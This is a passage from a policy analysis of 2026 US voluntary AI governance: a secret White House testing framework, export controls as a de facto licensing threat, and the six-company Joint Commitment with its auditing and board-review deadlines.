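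The administration had finished the detailed framework by 3 August, but an official gave CBS News no details of its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House went over the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others the next day and declined to publish it. It was still unpublished in September.

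Secrecy removes much of the reputational pressure that normally supports a voluntary scheme, because outsiders can't criticise a developer for breaking terms they have never seen. It also favours companies that took part in the discussions. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports complaints from smaller developers and quotes Representative Lori Trahan, who wants AI oversight in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

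### Is the testing really voluntary?

The order says it creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two newest models. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the controls made the framework "voluntary" in name only, because every developer now knows what may happen if it refuses.

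OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6 supports the argument. Altman wrote publicly at the time that OpenAI had been planning an "open access launch", so the government's request probably caused the delay. The evidence about other developers is weaker. Forlini reports that Google said in July it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, but Google may have done so willingly.

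The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank critical of the administration, accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but it wants Congress to require disclosure and give companies access to the courts. It worries most that officials who decide in secret who gets early access could show favouritism, for example by giving a new model to the Republican Party before an election and withholding it from the Democrats. There is no evidence that officials have done anything like this, but outsiders could not easily tell if they had.

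In Segerson and Miceli's terms, the possibility of another export letter is a strong threat backing the testing scheme, even if Congress never acts. But the threat gives developers a reason to cooperate only if cooperation makes a letter less likely, and Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 casts doubt on that.

### A "morally binding" commitment

On 29 September 2026, Trump met AI executives at the White House. According to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI then signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Trump published as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Microsoft and Amazon had signed the 2023 White House commitments but did not sign the accord.

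The Joint Commitment's four points cover internal controls, internal checks, independent audits and review by the board. The controls are meant to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended. Staff responsible for the controls should have enough authority to stop models from hacking into systems. An independent committee of the board would review reports on how well the controls work.

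The White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the developers' "tremendous self-policing" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it "a start". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

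Around the same time, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff warnings about security months before the Hugging Face break-in, according to Duball. Internal emails reportedly showed executives pressing for faster testing. These reports showed why self-policing might fail, since a company can appoint a team to monitor its models and still overrule it when a release is late.

Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter in mid-October. According to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

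The signatories agreed their first deadlines with the task force on 3 December. SpaceX took part in place of xAI, which it owns. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates. The right-hand column of the table is based on the earlier ranking of demands.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to | How much of a burden it is |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Weak: mostly salaries |
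| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Middle if the auditor gets real access, otherwise weak |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | Weak: a published plan |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Weak to middle, depending on how strict they are |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance | Weak: only an aim |

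None of these deadlines had passed by 6 December, so it is too early to say whether the companies will meet them. Hiring an auditor may change little for Anthropic, because the company has already given METR and other evaluators employee-like access. It could change more for the other signatories, particularly those with less experience of outside scrutiny.

Like Responsible Care, the Joint Commitment requires companies to set up certain functions but sets no standard for how safe their products must be. It is better in one respect, because it includes outside auditors from the beginning. But auditors need someone to report failures to. In the nuclear industry, that was a regulator that could shut down a reactor. The signatories have so far named nobody with comparable power over a model.

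Signing may also help a developer in court. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in. A developer facing such a suit could point to its audits and controls to show that it took reasonable care, as a chemical company could after an accident. That protection gives careful companies a good reason to join, but it would also attract careless ones.

### What the schemes obtained

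The demands developers have agreed to under these schemes are mostly weak or middle ones. The testing agreements gave officials early access to models. The longest delay a developer is known to have conceded under the June order was OpenAI's, at 13 days, and the most demanding point in the Joint Commitment is an audit. None of the schemes calls for a developer to pause training, use less computing power or stop using its models to build their successors.

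The government's influence over who gets early access comes closest to a strong demand. If CNBC's sources are right that OpenAI and Anthropic now need approval for their early partners, officials have taken over part of an important business decision. The companies probably accepted this because of the export letter, so their acceptance is better evidence for the value of a credible threat than for voluntary schemes in general.

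A simple comparison with 2023 suggests that Trump's opposition to federal legislation did not weaken the Joint Commitment. The Biden administration announced its commitments alongside a promise to pursue bipartisan legislation, in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. The companies said they intended to keep their promises until regulation covered "substantially the same issues", according to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023). Trump's agreement includes auditors and board review, which the 2023 promises lacked.

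But the two agreements were made in very different circumstances. By September 2026, developers had been through a summer of security incidents, three states had passed safety laws, and senators were negotiating a bill that would let the government block releases. Trump could make a federal law less likely, but he could not veto a state law or stop a lawsuit. Developers therefore had good reason to offer more than in 2023, whatever he thought of legislation.

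OpenAI and Anthropic were already calling for mandatory outside testing, so at least two of the six signatories were publicly willing to accept stronger rules if their rivals had to follow them too. The White House was negotiating with all six competitors together, yet it asked for less than that. Its opposition to legislation probably weakened the result by making it a less demanding negotiator.

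The administration had not completely settled its position. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says Washington was considering giving the agreement legal force, although Duball reports that Trump still opposed federal legislation. Some uncertainty about future legislation helps a voluntary scheme, because a company that is sure no law will come has little reason to do more than the minimum. The December deadlines came a month after the Democrats won the House of Representatives, which fits this theory, but the task force had been working since October and might have set the same dates anyway.

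There is little sign so far that the Joint Commitment has stopped a law. House Speaker Mike Johnson called consensus on AI legislation "elusive", but Congress had already been stuck for years. Two months after signing, Amodei published his plan for a much stronger law. The agreement could do more harm in 2027 if Congress passes a bill and Trump cites the companies' promises as a reason to veto it.

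### The case for starting with promises

Voluntary schemes take effect much faster than laws. The Joint Commitment's signatories are supposed to hire auditors a year before the Illinois audit requirement takes effect. Because these companies' models improve noticeably within months, a modest check now may be worth more than a stricter one a year later. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the agreement a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

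Regulators can also learn from voluntary schemes what to require. Before CAISI tests a model, nobody knows how long a useful test takes, which safeguards developers must switch off for it, or how much computing power it needs. A law written without that knowledge might require something useless. OpenAI's blueprint describes the 2023 commitments and the work with CAISI as building blocks for federal rules. California and the EU have already based rules on promises that developers first made voluntarily.

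This defence assumes that the lessons reach the people who write laws. Under the secret testing framework, CAISI's staff may learn a great deal, but almost none of it may reach Congress. The Joint Commitment could have the same problem. Unlike the Illinois law, the five dated commitments do not require a developer to publish an audit, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.
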